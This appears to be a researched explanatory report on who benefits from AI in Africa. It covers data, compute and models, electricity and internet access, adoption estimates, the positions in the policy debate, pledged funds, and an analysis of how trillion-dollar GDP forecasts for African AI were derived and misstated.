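# AI as a Solution to African Problems: Who Benefits from the AI Boom in Africa

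## Who is involved in Africa's AI boom and what counts as a benefit

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people normally do by thinking, such as reading an X-ray, translating a letter or answering a question. Most current systems learn from very large collections of examples. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, African governments have written AI strategies, foreign firms have announced data centres on the continent, and donors have paid for AI tools in clinics, schools and farming. Supporters hope that AI can make up for shortages of doctors, teachers and farm advisers. Critics doubt that it will, or expect companies outside Africa to keep most of what it earns. Conditions vary so much across Africa's 54 countries that what is true of South Africa often doesn't apply to Chad.

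### The layers of an AI product

A person who uses a chatbot sees only the final result of work that other people, often in other countries, have done.

The bottom layer of AI is data, meaning the text, pictures, recordings or records a system learns from. English speakers have put far more text online than speakers of most African languages have. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers that began as a volunteer effort, collects and publishes text in African languages to narrow that gap.

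People then have to sort much of the material by hand, a task called data annotation or labelling. A worker marks which photograph shows a diseased leaf, or which sentence contains a threat, and the system learns from the marks. In Nairobi, workers at the outsourcing firm Sama read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT.

Training AI models also takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in 2025 that it would put chips from the American company Nvidia into data centres in South Africa. Few African organisations could do the same. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that training a prominent model costs millions of dollars and, by one forecast, could cost a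 billion by 2027. They add that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres.

Training produces a model, the part that generates answers. A large language model (LLM) has learned from text and can write. Lelapa AI, a South African laboratory, built a small LLM called InkubaLM for five African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. It has 0.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. The largest Llama 3.1 model from Meta, Facebook's owner, has 405 billion.

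Finally, some organizations turn models into applications that people can use. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult, which checks the notes a clinician types during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Although the clinics are Kenyan, the tool runs on a model from OpenAI.

That split is common because the lower layers have fewer owners. Okolo and Raji write that well-funded companies in richer countries make most of the prominent models, and that everyone else has to use them whether or not they fit local needs. AI-related patents are even more concentrated, with China holding 69.7% and the United States 14.2%.

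### Who takes part

African governments buy AI systems, regulate them and compete to host data centers. By July 2025, Okolo and Raji counted 13 countries with an AI strategy or a draft policy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Tunisia and Zambia. Nigeria and Kenya also had AI bills before their parliaments. The African Union, which has 55 member states, endorsed a non-binding continental strategy in July 2024, and many of its members discussed AI again at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025.

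African leaders' priorities for AI have changed quickly. A few years ago, their policies dealt with ethics, digital skills and help for start-ups. When they met in Nairobi in May 2026, according to Ndege's *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (2026), they discussed cloud services, national control of data, regional computing capacity and local-language models.

Foreign companies supply most of the AI technology that African governments are discussing. Okolo and Raji list Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Baidu from China among the firms whose products become the standard. Huawei, also Chinese, sells network equipment and cloud services across the continent. Gulf investors arrived later with a great deal of money. In 2024, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a plan with Microsoft for a data centre in Kenya.

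Other organisations fund projects that private investors would not. The Gates Foundation gives grants for AI tools in health and farming, while the World Bank and the African Development Bank lend governments money for power lines, networks and digital systems. Smaller local start-ups such as Lelapa AI often rent foreign computing power and rely on foreign funding.

The remaining groups are the people who label data and moderate content, and the people who use the finished tools. They are the largest groups and have the least say in the contracts. Users often supply training data too, since developers can train on what they type, photograph or record.

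### Four kinds of benefit

When officials or companies say that AI "benefits Africa", they may mean any of four things.

One benefit of AI is better services. A patient gets the right diagnosis, a pupil learns to read sooner, or a farmer hears of a pest in time. Another is income for workers, which includes the wages of data labellers and programmers and the extra earnings of traders or farmers who use AI tools. A third is profit for owners and tax for states. Economists use the term value capture for the share of a product's gains that each party keeps. The last is control, meaning the power to decide how a system works, what data it takes, what it costs and when to switch it off. Digital sovereignty means that a state or community has this power over its own data, computing and AI systems.

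If Penda's tool works as intended, patients in Nairobi get fewer wrong prescriptions, but the clinicians' pay may not change. Any revenue from the model itself goes to OpenAI in San Francisco, which also sets the price, decides what the model may answer and chooses when to retire it. Patients still benefit, and a mother with a sick child may reasonably care only about that. But a minister who cites the clinic as proof that Kenya is gaining from AI has shown a gain in service, and has not shown whether Kenyans also gain in pay, profit or control.

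Conversely, a data centre's operator may pay rent and tax in a country where most people never use anything the centre computes.

### Who has power, a connection and AI

AI improves services only for people who can use it, either directly or through a nurse, teacher or official. Using it usually requires electricity. In 2024, 62% of Africans had electricity, up from 45% in 2010, according to *Tracking SDG7* (2026), an analysis by Sustainable Energy for All, an international organisation that promotes energy access. The population grew by almost as many people as gained electricity, so the number without it fell only from 591 million to 581 million. Most of them live in rural areas. In sub-Saharan Africa, 83% of city dwellers have electricity, compared with 33% of rural people. The number of rural people there without it rose from 376 million in 2010 to 447 million in 2024, according to the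 World Bank (2026).

Connection rates vary greatly between countries. Egypt, Tunisia and Mauritius have connected nearly everybody. The seven countries below are all among the 19 in Africa with the most people still unconnected.

| Country | Share with electricity, 2019 | Share with electricity, 2024 | People without it, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 6.8% | 5.4% | 11.3 million |
| Chad | 8.4% | 13.4% | 17.6 million |
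| DR Congo | 19.1% | 22.5% | 84.7 million |
| Burkina Faso | 17.6% | 34.0% | 15.5 million |
| Tanzania | 37.7% | 52.4% | 32.7 million |
| Nigeria | 55.4% | 62.5% | 87.2 million |
| Kenya | 69.7% | 77.0% | 13.0 million |

Even these numbers make access to electricity look better than it is, because the threshold is very low. SEforALL counts a household as connected if it gets at least four hours of supply and 12 watt-hours a day, which is less than many current smartphones need for a full charge.

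Internet use lags behind access to electricity, mostly for reasons other than coverage. Mobile broadband covers 92% of Africans, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to figures from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, cited in allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026). The GSMA blames the price of phones, weak digital skills and a lack of relevant content. In the rest of the world, 66% of people used mobile internet on their own device at the end of 2025, Camara (2026) reports in *Fracture numérique*.

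The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, uses a wider measure that does not require people to own the device they use. *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (ITU, 2025) puts the share of people online in the ITU's Africa region at 36% for 2025. That region leaves out Egypt, Morocco and other countries that the ITU groups with the Arab States, where 70% are online, so the two percentages describe different sets of people. Cost explains part of the gap. In the world's least developed countries, most of which are African, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income per head, three times the usual target of 2% (ITU, 2026).

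AI use is harder to measure, and estimates can vary widely. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, reports a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults said they had used at least one AI tool in the past month, the highest share in the world. Microsoft's estimate for Kenya is 8.7%. Reframed's *South Africa's AI adoption is outpacing the continent* explains the gap. The survey, by the research company GWI, included AI features inside programs such as Canva and Microsoft Office. Microsoft counts only standalone tools like ChatGPT and Gemini, and measures their users as a share of all working-age people, online or not. Both figures could be right. The survey gives some indication of how eager connected Kenyans are to use AI, but Microsoft's estimate is more useful for judging how many Kenyans AI reaches.

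In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images), according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The South African news site TechCentral lists the African results: 23.1% in South Africa, about 15% in Namibia and Botswana, 14.8% in Egypt, 10.1% in Nigeria, and below 8% in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia. Access to electricity alone does not explain the ranking, since Kenya has a higher connection rate than Nigeria but lower estimated AI use.

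Small differences between these estimates may not be meaningful, though. Microsoft measures activity on its own platforms and scales it up to whole populations, which is a shaky method where most people go online by phone. For many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, it lacks the data to do even that and uses the regional average instead, so several have identical values, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The gap between South Africa and Ethiopia is probably real, but the ranking of countries near the bottom may mean nothing.

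### Four positions in the debate

People who agree on all these numbers still disagree about what AI will do for Africa. In *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (Africa Is Country, July 2026), Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke describe eight competing "frames", each of which draws attention to some people and problems and away from others. Three of these frames match positions that governments, companies and critics now argue over.

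The most hopeful view is that AI can speed up African development through leapfrogging, or skipping stages that richer countries went through, as many Africans got mobile phones without waiting for a landline. Nyamnjoh and Timcke call this story "African renaissance 2.0" and find it in the African Union's strategy. In their view, it hides the debt, dependence on others' infrastructure and uneven ownership that make a shortcut attractive.

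A harsher position, which Nyamnjoh and Timcke call the anti-colonial frame, is that AI repeats colonial extraction because African data, labour and minerals go into systems whose owners and profits are elsewhere. They take this position seriously but object that it can imply Africans have no room to bargain, and can blur the differences between those who lose and those who do well.

Supporters of the sovereignty position hold that Africans should own and control the data, computing and models they depend on. Nyamnjoh and Timcke find this position in South Africa's policy on data and cloud computing. They object that a state can declare authority over systems it still rents from foreign firms, and that government control is not the same as public control.

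Their map leaves out the remaining position, that AI hype, meaning claims that run ahead of the evidence, distracts from basic needs such as power, water, teachers and nurses. All eight of their frames assume that AI matters a great deal to Africa's future, for good or ill. Someone who holds this view doubts that, at least for the next decade, and would point to the 5.4% in South Sudan.

The positions also weigh the four benefits differently. Believers in leapfrogging talk mostly about services and growth, and those who warn of hype reply that the services have not arrived. Critics of extraction look at wages and profit. Advocates of sovereignty put control first, partly because they expect income to follow from it. One benefit can come without another, as in language technology, where Nyamnjoh and Timcke point out that an AI system may work well in Wolof or Zulu and still belong to an arrangement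 that outsiders run for their own gain.

Few people hold only one of these views. Advocates of sovereignty borrow from the anti-colonial critique, and a minister can promise both rapid progress and a sovereign cloud in the same speech.

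## The case that AI can speed up African development

People who expect AI to speed up African development usually start with the shortage of trained professionals. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. To match that rate by training doctors alone, the region would need thirteen times as many as it has now, and more as its population grows. Each doctor takes about six years to train. Many schools also lack teachers, and many farmers have no adviser to ask. Even a government that did everything right would need decades to close these gaps.

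The argument is that AI can supply some of the missing expertise even if it can't replace doctors. A rural nurse who sees an unfamiliar rash could describe it to an LLM and get a list of possible causes, with advice on when to send the patient to hospital. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) has similar hopes for spoken farming advice in local languages, credit tools for market traders and maintenance systems for factories.

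AI is also getting cheaper quickly. "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. A tool that is too expensive for a health ministry today may cost very little in two years.

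Finally, optimists point out that Africans skipped the landline and went straight to mobile phones. Perhaps a country can also bring expert advice to its villages without first training as many specialists as richer countries did. Maxwell Gomera of UNDP makes this leapfrogging argument in *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* (2025), saying that AI lets countries bypass outdated systems. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, told a summit in Geneva in July 2026 that Africa is well placed to play a key role in the digital economy, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

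The low price and the example of the phone only matter where a lack of expertise holds a service back. In a clinic without antibiotics, a correct diagnosis does little for the patient. A country that has trained doctors but can't pay them is short of money rather than expertise. Most optimists accept some version of this when they write policy. Claver Gatete, who heads the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), told a panel in 2024 that "if you are not connected you cannot even talk about AI" and asked for investment in energy as well as networks, according to UNECA's *Africa needs effective policies and infrastructure to prosper from artificial intelligence* (2024).

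### What governments and companies have committed to

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which ministers adopted in Accra in July 2024, is the fullest official statement of the case. It names farming, health, education, public services and climate adaptation as the main sectors for using AI, and sets out fifteen areas of action. It bases its optimism on Africa's young population, the spread of mobile phones and the growth of digital finance. It counts more than 2,400 organisations working on AI in Africa, of which 41% are start-ups and 726 are in South Africa.

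The African Union's AI strategy aims to speed up development, but its timetable is slow. It sets aside 2025 and 2026 for rules, national strategies and fundraising, and 2027 for a review, with core projects starting in 2028. The strategy has no budget, but recommends a regional fund and two forums on financing before 2030. It leaves most of the work to member states.

Rwanda hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025, with almost 2,000 delegates. The summit produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Okolo (2025), who attended and objected to the hype there, writes in *AI is not Africa's savior* that 49 of the African Union's 55 members signed the declaration. The Kenyan company Qhala, the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa and a Rwandan technology centre led the drafting. The Gates Foundation supported the launch, according to *Historic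 Declaration on Artificial Intelligence Launched at Global AI Summit on Africa* (Omilana, 2025).

The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (AI Expo Africa, 2025) commits its signatories to broad aims, including making Africa a global leader in ethical and trustworthy AI. Delegates also endorsed, "in principle", an Africa AI Council to shape strategy, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025). CIO Africa's *Africa's AI Declaration Is A Good Start* welcomed the ambition but called parts of the document "very, very fluffy".

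Company programmes are smaller and more specific. Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* (Boa-Guehe, 2026) describes an agreement with the African Union Commission to bring the company's education software to universities in all 55 member states and to train at least 150,000 students and staff by 2027, or about 2,700 people per country. Google has also signed an agreement with Ghana's education ministry, and its charitable arm supports a UNICEF project to build Google's tools into Kenya's new school curriculum. Google also reports gains in mathematics from a trial it ran with nearly 1,800 pupils in Sierra Leone. These programmes may well help students, but they also put Google's products in front of future customers, so the number of people trained is a poor measure of how much a country has benefited.

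### How much of the money has arrived

The largest promise made at Kigali was a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would draw on public, private and charitable money (Khoza, 2025, *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*). That is about $41 for each of the continent's 1.46 billion people. An analysis on allAfrica describes the aims as lifting 11 million people out of poverty and creating 500,000 jobs a year by 2030.

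Twenty months later, the fund does not appear to have paid out anything, and officials have since announced other funds. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and UNDP launched the "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in Nairobi. In October their staff met in Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery", and said it would begin with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. UNDP speaks of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year, which means directing money from governments, lenders and investors. It says the capital already exists but "needs a shared focus", so most of it is presumably not committed yet.

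The African Development Bank's *Africa's AI Productivity Gain* (2025) called on lenders and donors to raise the first $4 billion of a separate AI growth fund by December 2026. In November 2026, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a new $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion, according to Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (2026).

Okolo notes that earlier international declarations on AI were also unclear about what became of their funding commitments. The African Development Bank estimates that investors have actually put over $500 million into African start-ups working on AI or closely related technology since 2021, which is less than 1% of the sum announced in Kigali.

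### Where the trillion-dollar forecasts come from

Supporters often cite forecasts, the best known of which is that AI could add $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. The African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025) uses this figure, as did Google's director for West Africa at a summit in Abuja, according to Ecofin Agency's *AI Could Add $1.5 Trillion to Africa's GDP by 2030* (2024).

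The African Union's strategy credits the number to the consultancy PwC, but the PwC study it cites, *Sizing the prize* (2017), has no figure for Africa alone. The study estimated that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, including $7.0 trillion in China and $3.7 trillion in North America. It included Africa in "Rest of world", a group that would gain $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of its GDP. According to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, this group covers Africa, Oceania and the remaining Asian markets.

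The forecast that AI could add $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy appears to come from Vera Songwe, a former head of UNECA. *Microsoft Believes AI Can Truly Inject $1.5 trillion into Africa's Economy* (Oluka, 2024) reports that Africa could gain that much by capturing 10% of an AI market worth $15.7 trillion. The 10% is a target, and the $15.7 trillion is PwC's estimate of the extra output AI would bring to the whole economy, including farms and shops that use it, rather than the size of the AI market. *AI Predicted to Drive $2.9 Trillion Growth in Africa by 2030* (Ranjan, 2024) cites a GSMA figure of 2.5% for Africa's actual share of the global AI market. Using that share instead of 10% would reduce the forecast to about $390 billion.

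SAP's *AI projected to add $1.5 trillion in Africa by 2030* (2025) predicts the $1.5 trillion gain "if the continent captures 10%" of the market. The African Union's press release omits this condition and adds that $1.5 trillion is 6% of Africa's GDP. A UNECA brief gives 5.6%, which is PwC's percentage for the whole "Rest of world" group.

The percentage and the dollar figure can't both be right. If $1.5 trillion were 6% of Africa's GDP, that GDP would be $25 trillion, but the strategy itself puts it at about $3.4 trillion. PwC's 5.6% of that would be roughly $190 billion, about an eighth of the $1.5 trillion claimed. UNECA's 2024 article, Microsoft and UNDP have similarly misstated the $1.2 trillion figure by presenting it as Africa's alone.

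A newer forecast from the African Development Bank says AI could add $1 trillion a year to African GDP by 2035. The bank commissioned the study, as WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025) notes, and the consulting firm Bazara Tech carried it out for a G20 working group, according to the African Development Bank's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025). The study uses Songwe's method with different inputs. According to theGBJournal's *Artificial Intelligence could generate up to US $1 trillion in additional GDP* (2025), these are a $25 trillion gain to the world economy from AI by 2035 and a 4% share for Africa. The sector figures, such as $200 billion for farming, are parts of the $1 trillion.

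| Forecast for Africa | World gain it starts from | Share assumed for Africa | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion by 2030 | $15.7 trillion | 10% | SAP, African Union |
| $110–220 billion a year | $2.2–4.4 trillion a year | 5% | African Union |
| $1 trillion by 2035 | $25 trillion | 4% | African Development Bank |
| $250 billion by 2035 | $25 trillion | 1% | African Development Bank |

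The bank's forecast therefore depends on the 4% share. Africa has just under 3% of world GDP today, so the bank assumes that African countries will gain more from AI, relative to their size, than the average country. It bases this on rapid, simultaneous progress in data, computing, skills, trust and capital. On the bank's index of readiness, Africa scores 32 out of 100 and the G20 countries score 68. If progress stalls and pilot projects never grow, the bank expects a share of about 1%, or $250 billion. *The State of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Africa* (Jain, 2026) gives both forecasts, but headlines use the larger one.

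PwC's 2017 study predicted smaller gains from AI in poorer countries because businesses there would adopt it much more slowly. Its later *Value in Motion* research estimates that AI could add up to 15 percentage points to world output over a decade and up to 4.9 points to Africa's, IT-Online reports. The African Development Bank's baseline for 2035 is a $4.23 trillion African economy, and 4.9% of that is about $207 billion, so PwC's best case for Africa is slightly below the bank's pessimistic one.

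PwC's newer report, *Value in motion*, uses a more careful method than a single multiplication. Experts wrote scenarios in workshops, and modellers turned these into numbers, guided by published studies where they could find them. The result is still a scenario. The African Union's strategy acknowledges the weakness behind all these forecasts: "Evidence on the social and economic impact of AI on Africa is lacking." This statement comes just before McKinsey's global total and Africa's hypothetical 5% share.

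Job forecasts are just as uncertain. SAP expects 230 million new digital jobs in Africa by 2030. The African Development Bank expects 35 to 40 million jobs by 2035, and UNDP says its initiative could contribute to 25 million jobs. These forecasts don't all count the same thing, and SAP's covers digital work in general, not only AI jobs.

### How far the comparison with phones holds

Mobile phones spread fast because the requirements were few. An operator needed a licence, some masts and power, which a diesel generator could supply. Operators earned money from the first call, so private investors paid for most of the network. Customers bought a cheap handset and small amounts of credit. They didn't need to know how to read, and a call worked as well in Hausa as in English.

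People usually need a data connection, and often a smartphone, to use AI. The model must also be trained on their language, and the African Union lists the lack of data in African languages as a barrier to tools that understand speech or text. AI also needs data centres, though these can be in another country. Gomera compares the electricity use of a mid-sized data centre to that of 50,000 homes.

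A mobile phone can fully replace a landline, but AI can do only part of a doctor's job. It can suggest that a child has pneumonia, but somebody still has to examine the child and supply the drug. Likewise, a farmer who learns which pest is eating the maize may still be unable to afford the pesticide. AI's mistakes can also be harder to notice than a bad phone line, because patients often can't tell that a diagnosis is wrong.

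The phone precedent is also incomplete. Mobile phones let people skip landlines, but they still need charging, which is hard without electricity at home. The move from phone calls to the internet is far from finished, since most Africans with mobile broadband coverage don't use it on a device of their own. AI services that people must reach on their own phones will face the same obstacles.

### How the optimists reply

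The optimists' best reply is that most people don't need to use AI themselves to benefit from it. A clinic with one nurse and one connected phone may serve several thousand patients, and a school needs only a few devices to help its teachers plan lessons. AI's reach then depends on how many clinics and schools have power, a signal and staff, and providing these is much easier than providing everyone with a smartphone. This approach does little for places without a nurse or teacher.

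Supporters of leapfrogging can also point out that African countries don't have to build AI to use it. This is true, but it doesn't justify much of what they ask for. A ministry that wants diagnostic advice in its clinics needs a contract, some phones, staff training and a way to check the results. The African Union and the African Development Bank also want data centres, specialised chips and thousands of engineers. There may be good reasons to want those, but quick improvements in clinics and schools don't depend on them, and the case for speed would still hold if the $60 billion fund never opened.

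A third answer is that the money may not be wasted even if AI disappoints. Okolo, a critic of the hype, accepts that spending on electricity, networks and education for the sake of AI could still leave countries better off. This depends on where the spending goes, since a power line to a data centre on the edge of a capital does nothing for a village 300 kilometres away. Gomera, who is on the optimists' side, argues that governments should keep AI for their most serious problems because each rack of servers uses power that could have gone to hospitals or small businesses.

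Falling prices are a weaker reply than they seem because Epoch AI measured only the cost of running the model. Mobile data is still expensive in the poorest countries, and phones and nurses' salaries don't fall 13-fold in a year. When a model's answers cost almost nothing, these other costs make up nearly all of the total.

Optimists also argue that delay does harm. Ousman Bah, the Gambia's communications minister, told the UNECA panel that Africa should not wait for regulations to be in place before embracing AI. Some patients can't see a doctor this year, which is a strong reason to try AI tools but a weaker reason to buy a national system before anyone has tested it on a few hundred people.

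The African Development Bank warns that if only eight or ten countries become ready for AI, regional infrastructure will be underused and the gains will shrink. Its trillion-dollar forecast therefore depends partly on countries such as Chad, where most people have no electricity, becoming ready for AI within nine years.

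## The case that AI hype distracts from Africa's basic needs

Some of the sharpest critics of AI promises in Africa work on AI themselves. Chinasa Okolo, who objected to the hype at the Kigali summit, studies AI policy and is a former fellow of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Kathleen Siminyu had worked in AI for eight years, focusing on African languages, when she warned against the hype, as she recounts in *AI will have a huge impact on Africa*. Both reject technosolutionism, the belief that technology is the main way to solve social problems, but neither opposes AI itself. Siminyu wants digital platforms to support African languages as well as they support English, and Okolo recommends small models that can run on phones.

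Critics of AI hype argue that poor services mostly have causes that aren't technical, so a tool can remove only part of the problem. They say companies that sell AI earn more if governments believe otherwise. They also argue that hype can do harm even when the tools work, because governments and donors have limited money and staff, and a project they pick because of hype displaces another.

### What a tool leaves unsolved

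Siminyu uses Kenya's schools as an example. In 2013 the government promised a laptop to every child starting primary school. It suspended the plan in 2019 and promised a cheaper alternative, a computer laboratory in each public school. Siminyu finds current proposals for AI tools that teach young children to read exciting, but thinks Kenya would gain more from building schools, training teachers and paying bursaries. She also thinks it is unfair to try experimental tools on children. The laptop plan failed because it wasn't delivered, so it is weak evidence of whether laptops would have helped pupils, but it does show that a ministry can spend years on a promise it can't carry out.

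Siminyu recalls that about twenty years ago, development programmes placed hopes in computer skills similar to those behind the Kenyan plan. Nanjala Nyabola, a lawyer and political analyst based in Nairobi, told The Republic, a Nigerian magazine, that leapfrogging is a "magic wand" rather than a strategy. She asks where the rural women who fetch water appear in plans for AI. Somebody who walks 35 kilometres for two litres of drinking water, she says, would think about an AI system's water use from the start.

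Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have estimated how much the missing basics matter. In *Unlocking the Potential*, Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) estimate what AI would add to sub-Saharan Africa's economy if conditions stayed as they are. For each sector, they multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of workers or firms that use it, and the cost it saves on each task. They then weight the sectors by size, add them up, and allow for the extra investment that AI would attract.

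About four-fifths of jobs in the region involve work that AI hardly affects so far, much of it farming, and fewer than 10% of people use AI. The estimated total gain over ten years is therefore 0.2% in productivity and 0.4% in GDP. The same method gives a productivity gain of about 1% for Europe. The estimate multiplies the share of jobs affected, the share of people using AI, and the gain from using it, so a much better model adds little where hardly anyone can use it.

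The IMF team writes that many countries lack cheap and reliable infrastructure to run AI tools more than they lack the tools themselves. About 78% of firms in the region report regular power cuts, which cost them 8.4% of annual sales on average. If electricity, internet and skills improve and AI spreads into sectors such as farming, the GDP gain could reach about 4% over the decade.

The low estimate describes current conditions and isn't a forecast. It may also be too low, since it rests on the assumption that AI will do little for farming, and the IMF team thinks giving farmers advice by phone could help a lot. Even so, the 4% is far below the African Development Bank's $1 trillion, which would be about a quarter of the continent's economy in 2035.

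Global Issues' *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI—If It Moves Now* (2026), an article on the IMF research, calls the gain from AI at current levels of preparedness "little more than a rounding error" and concludes that governments should hurry to prepare. A critic could use the same figure to argue for building power lines, whatever happens to AI.

### Who gains from the larger claim

At a session in Kigali sponsored by Google, the AI company Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University, organisers handed out a report claiming that "AI is the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa". Okolo uses the report as her main example of technosolutionism. Many of her readers would agree that AI can help clinics and schools, but the word "only" rules out transforming them by hiring nurses or repairing classrooms.

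Okolo's explanation is that technology companies want to sell to consumers, businesses and governments, and African governments are probably the largest market for AI on the continent. A health minister who thinks AI is the only option will mostly want to know how soon it can start, instead of comparing its price with those of other options. Sand Technologies had a commercial interest of this kind, since Cassava Technologies (2025) announced at the same summit that the two firms would work together to sell AI services and rented chips across Africa. Okolo names the session's sponsors but not the report's writers, so the sentence may not be Google's or Sand's own.

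A seller's interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Critics have funders too; Google, for example, gives money to Brookings, which published Okolo's article and disclosed the donation beneath it. Siminyu argues against her own interest, because researchers like her can apply for the AI funding she questions.

Organizations that don't sell AI also make large claims about it. *Foresight Africa 2025–2030* (2025), from Brookings, which also published Okolo, says AI could double the growth rate of African economies by 2035. A vice-president of the African Development Bank called AI "a necessity" at a session the bank held with Google's AI researchers, according to Newstrends. Governments can also gain from calling something AI, as Kenya's did when it presented a formula for setting health premiums that way. Okolo's account of incentives explains the companies'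 claims well, but development banks and think tanks must have other reasons, perhaps including the attention and funding that bold forecasts attract.

### How a claim travels

Google commissioned a policy blueprint for Africa from the consultancy Nextrade Group. Avni's *A Blueprint for a New Era of African Innovation*, which announced it on Google's blog, said AI could add over $30 billion to Africa's economy and gave three examples: ultrasound checks in remote areas, village electrification and job searches on phones. In December 2024, *Google's Roadmap for Africa* (Ranjan, 2024), an article on the trade site TechAfrica News, repeated the passage almost word for word. The figure and examples then appeared in *A policy blueprint for era of AI*, an opinion piece in the Kenyan newspaper Nation that credits the figure to a study by a firm called Public First. The opinion piece describes the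 $30 billion as a yearly gain for sub-Saharan Africa, whereas Google's post gives it as a sum for Africa with no time period.

A reader who saw the figure in all three places could easily mistake it for three separate findings. The figure is modest, a fiftieth of the $1.5 trillion that Google's director for West Africa cited the same year, so the repetition spread a company's description of its own products more than an inflated forecast.

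Opinion articles can make bigger claims for AI than the companies do. In the week of the Kigali summit, African Business' *Africa's AI moment* (2025) said AI offers a kind of development that "does not depend on external aid, imported technologies or legacy infrastructure". Most AI in Africa depends on all three, since the chips and leading models are foreign, donors pay for many of the tools, and data centres need a grid. The article also recommended *Governing in the Age of AI*, a report by the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank. The report tells African governments to embrace new technology "not as an option but as a fundamental necessity".

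*AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2025), published in *Digital Journalism*, examines how African news sites cover AI. The researchers began with 44,572 links to stories from June 2022 to December 2023 and kept the 7,699 articles, from 26 countries, that had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline. South Africa and Nigeria accounted for 73% of these. To keep the two from dominating the sample, the team randomly chose about 100 articles from each of the countries with the most coverage and used nearly all the articles from the others. Of the 948 articles selected, 724 remained after the team dropped dead links and unreadable pages. The researchers recorded each article's section and author, counted the most frequent words, and read the texts for the hopes and fears they appealed to.

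| Who wrote the article | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| African journalists and content creators | 29% |
| Western news organisations | 21% |
| Asian news organisations | 12% |
| Western journalists | 5% |
| African news organisations | 4% |
| Researchers | 4% |

The study's numbers don't support its conclusion that Western authors dominate the coverage. African authors and outlets wrote 33% of the articles, and Western ones wrote 26%. Foreign authors lead only if Asian outlets are included, which raises their share to 38%. The small share for researchers is more significant, because companies' press releases made up 9% of the sample, more than twice as much.

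The French news agency AFP wrote 15% of the articles, and Research Snipers, a gadget news site, wrote 13%. One Research Snipers piece, on AI in real estate analysis, ran in Libya's *Tripoli Post*. Not all of the foreign coverage was hype. One AFP story was headlined "Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics".

Technology sections carried 36% of the articles, business sections 19% and education sections 1%. "Google", "Microsoft" and "ChatGPT" were among the most frequent words, while "Africa" and "African" were scarce. The researchers found plenty of worry about job losses and deepfakes but judged that optimism usually outweighed it. They also count alarmed coverage as hype, whereas the usual complaint is about exaggerated benefits.

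The study is decent evidence that promotional material reaches African readers as news, but weaker evidence of the consequences. Nkoala and colleagues argue that such coverage pushes officials and funders towards hasty pilot projects, but they didn't test this. They also didn't compare AI stories with stories about water or hospitals, so they can't show that one displaced the other. Their search for English phrases would have missed most articles in French, Arabic or Portuguese, and it ended before the African Union adopted its strategy.

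### Whether AI takes money from anything else

The budget argument rests on opportunity cost, which is what a buyer gives up by choosing one thing over another. Suppose a district can afford either an AI diagnostic tool for its twenty clinics or solar panels for eight of them. Even if the tool works as promised, it may be the worse purchase if the clinics lose their vaccines in every power cut. Hype distorts the choice because officials end up comparing the known benefits of the panels with the advertised benefits of the tool.

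There is little evidence that AI hype has diverted money from basic needs. Siminyu writes that AI programmes in the development sector get as much as five times the funding they got five years earlier, and that some of the money came from anti-poverty programmes, but she doesn't name any programme that lost funding.

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation announced record spending of $9 billion for the year (Beasley, 2026). It plans to hold that total steady for five years, according to Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026). In September it promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years, about 6% of its planned spending for that period. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, expects the AI figure to grow, according to Bishop's *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026). If the total stays fixed and the AI share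 grows, the foundation will have to spend less on other work.

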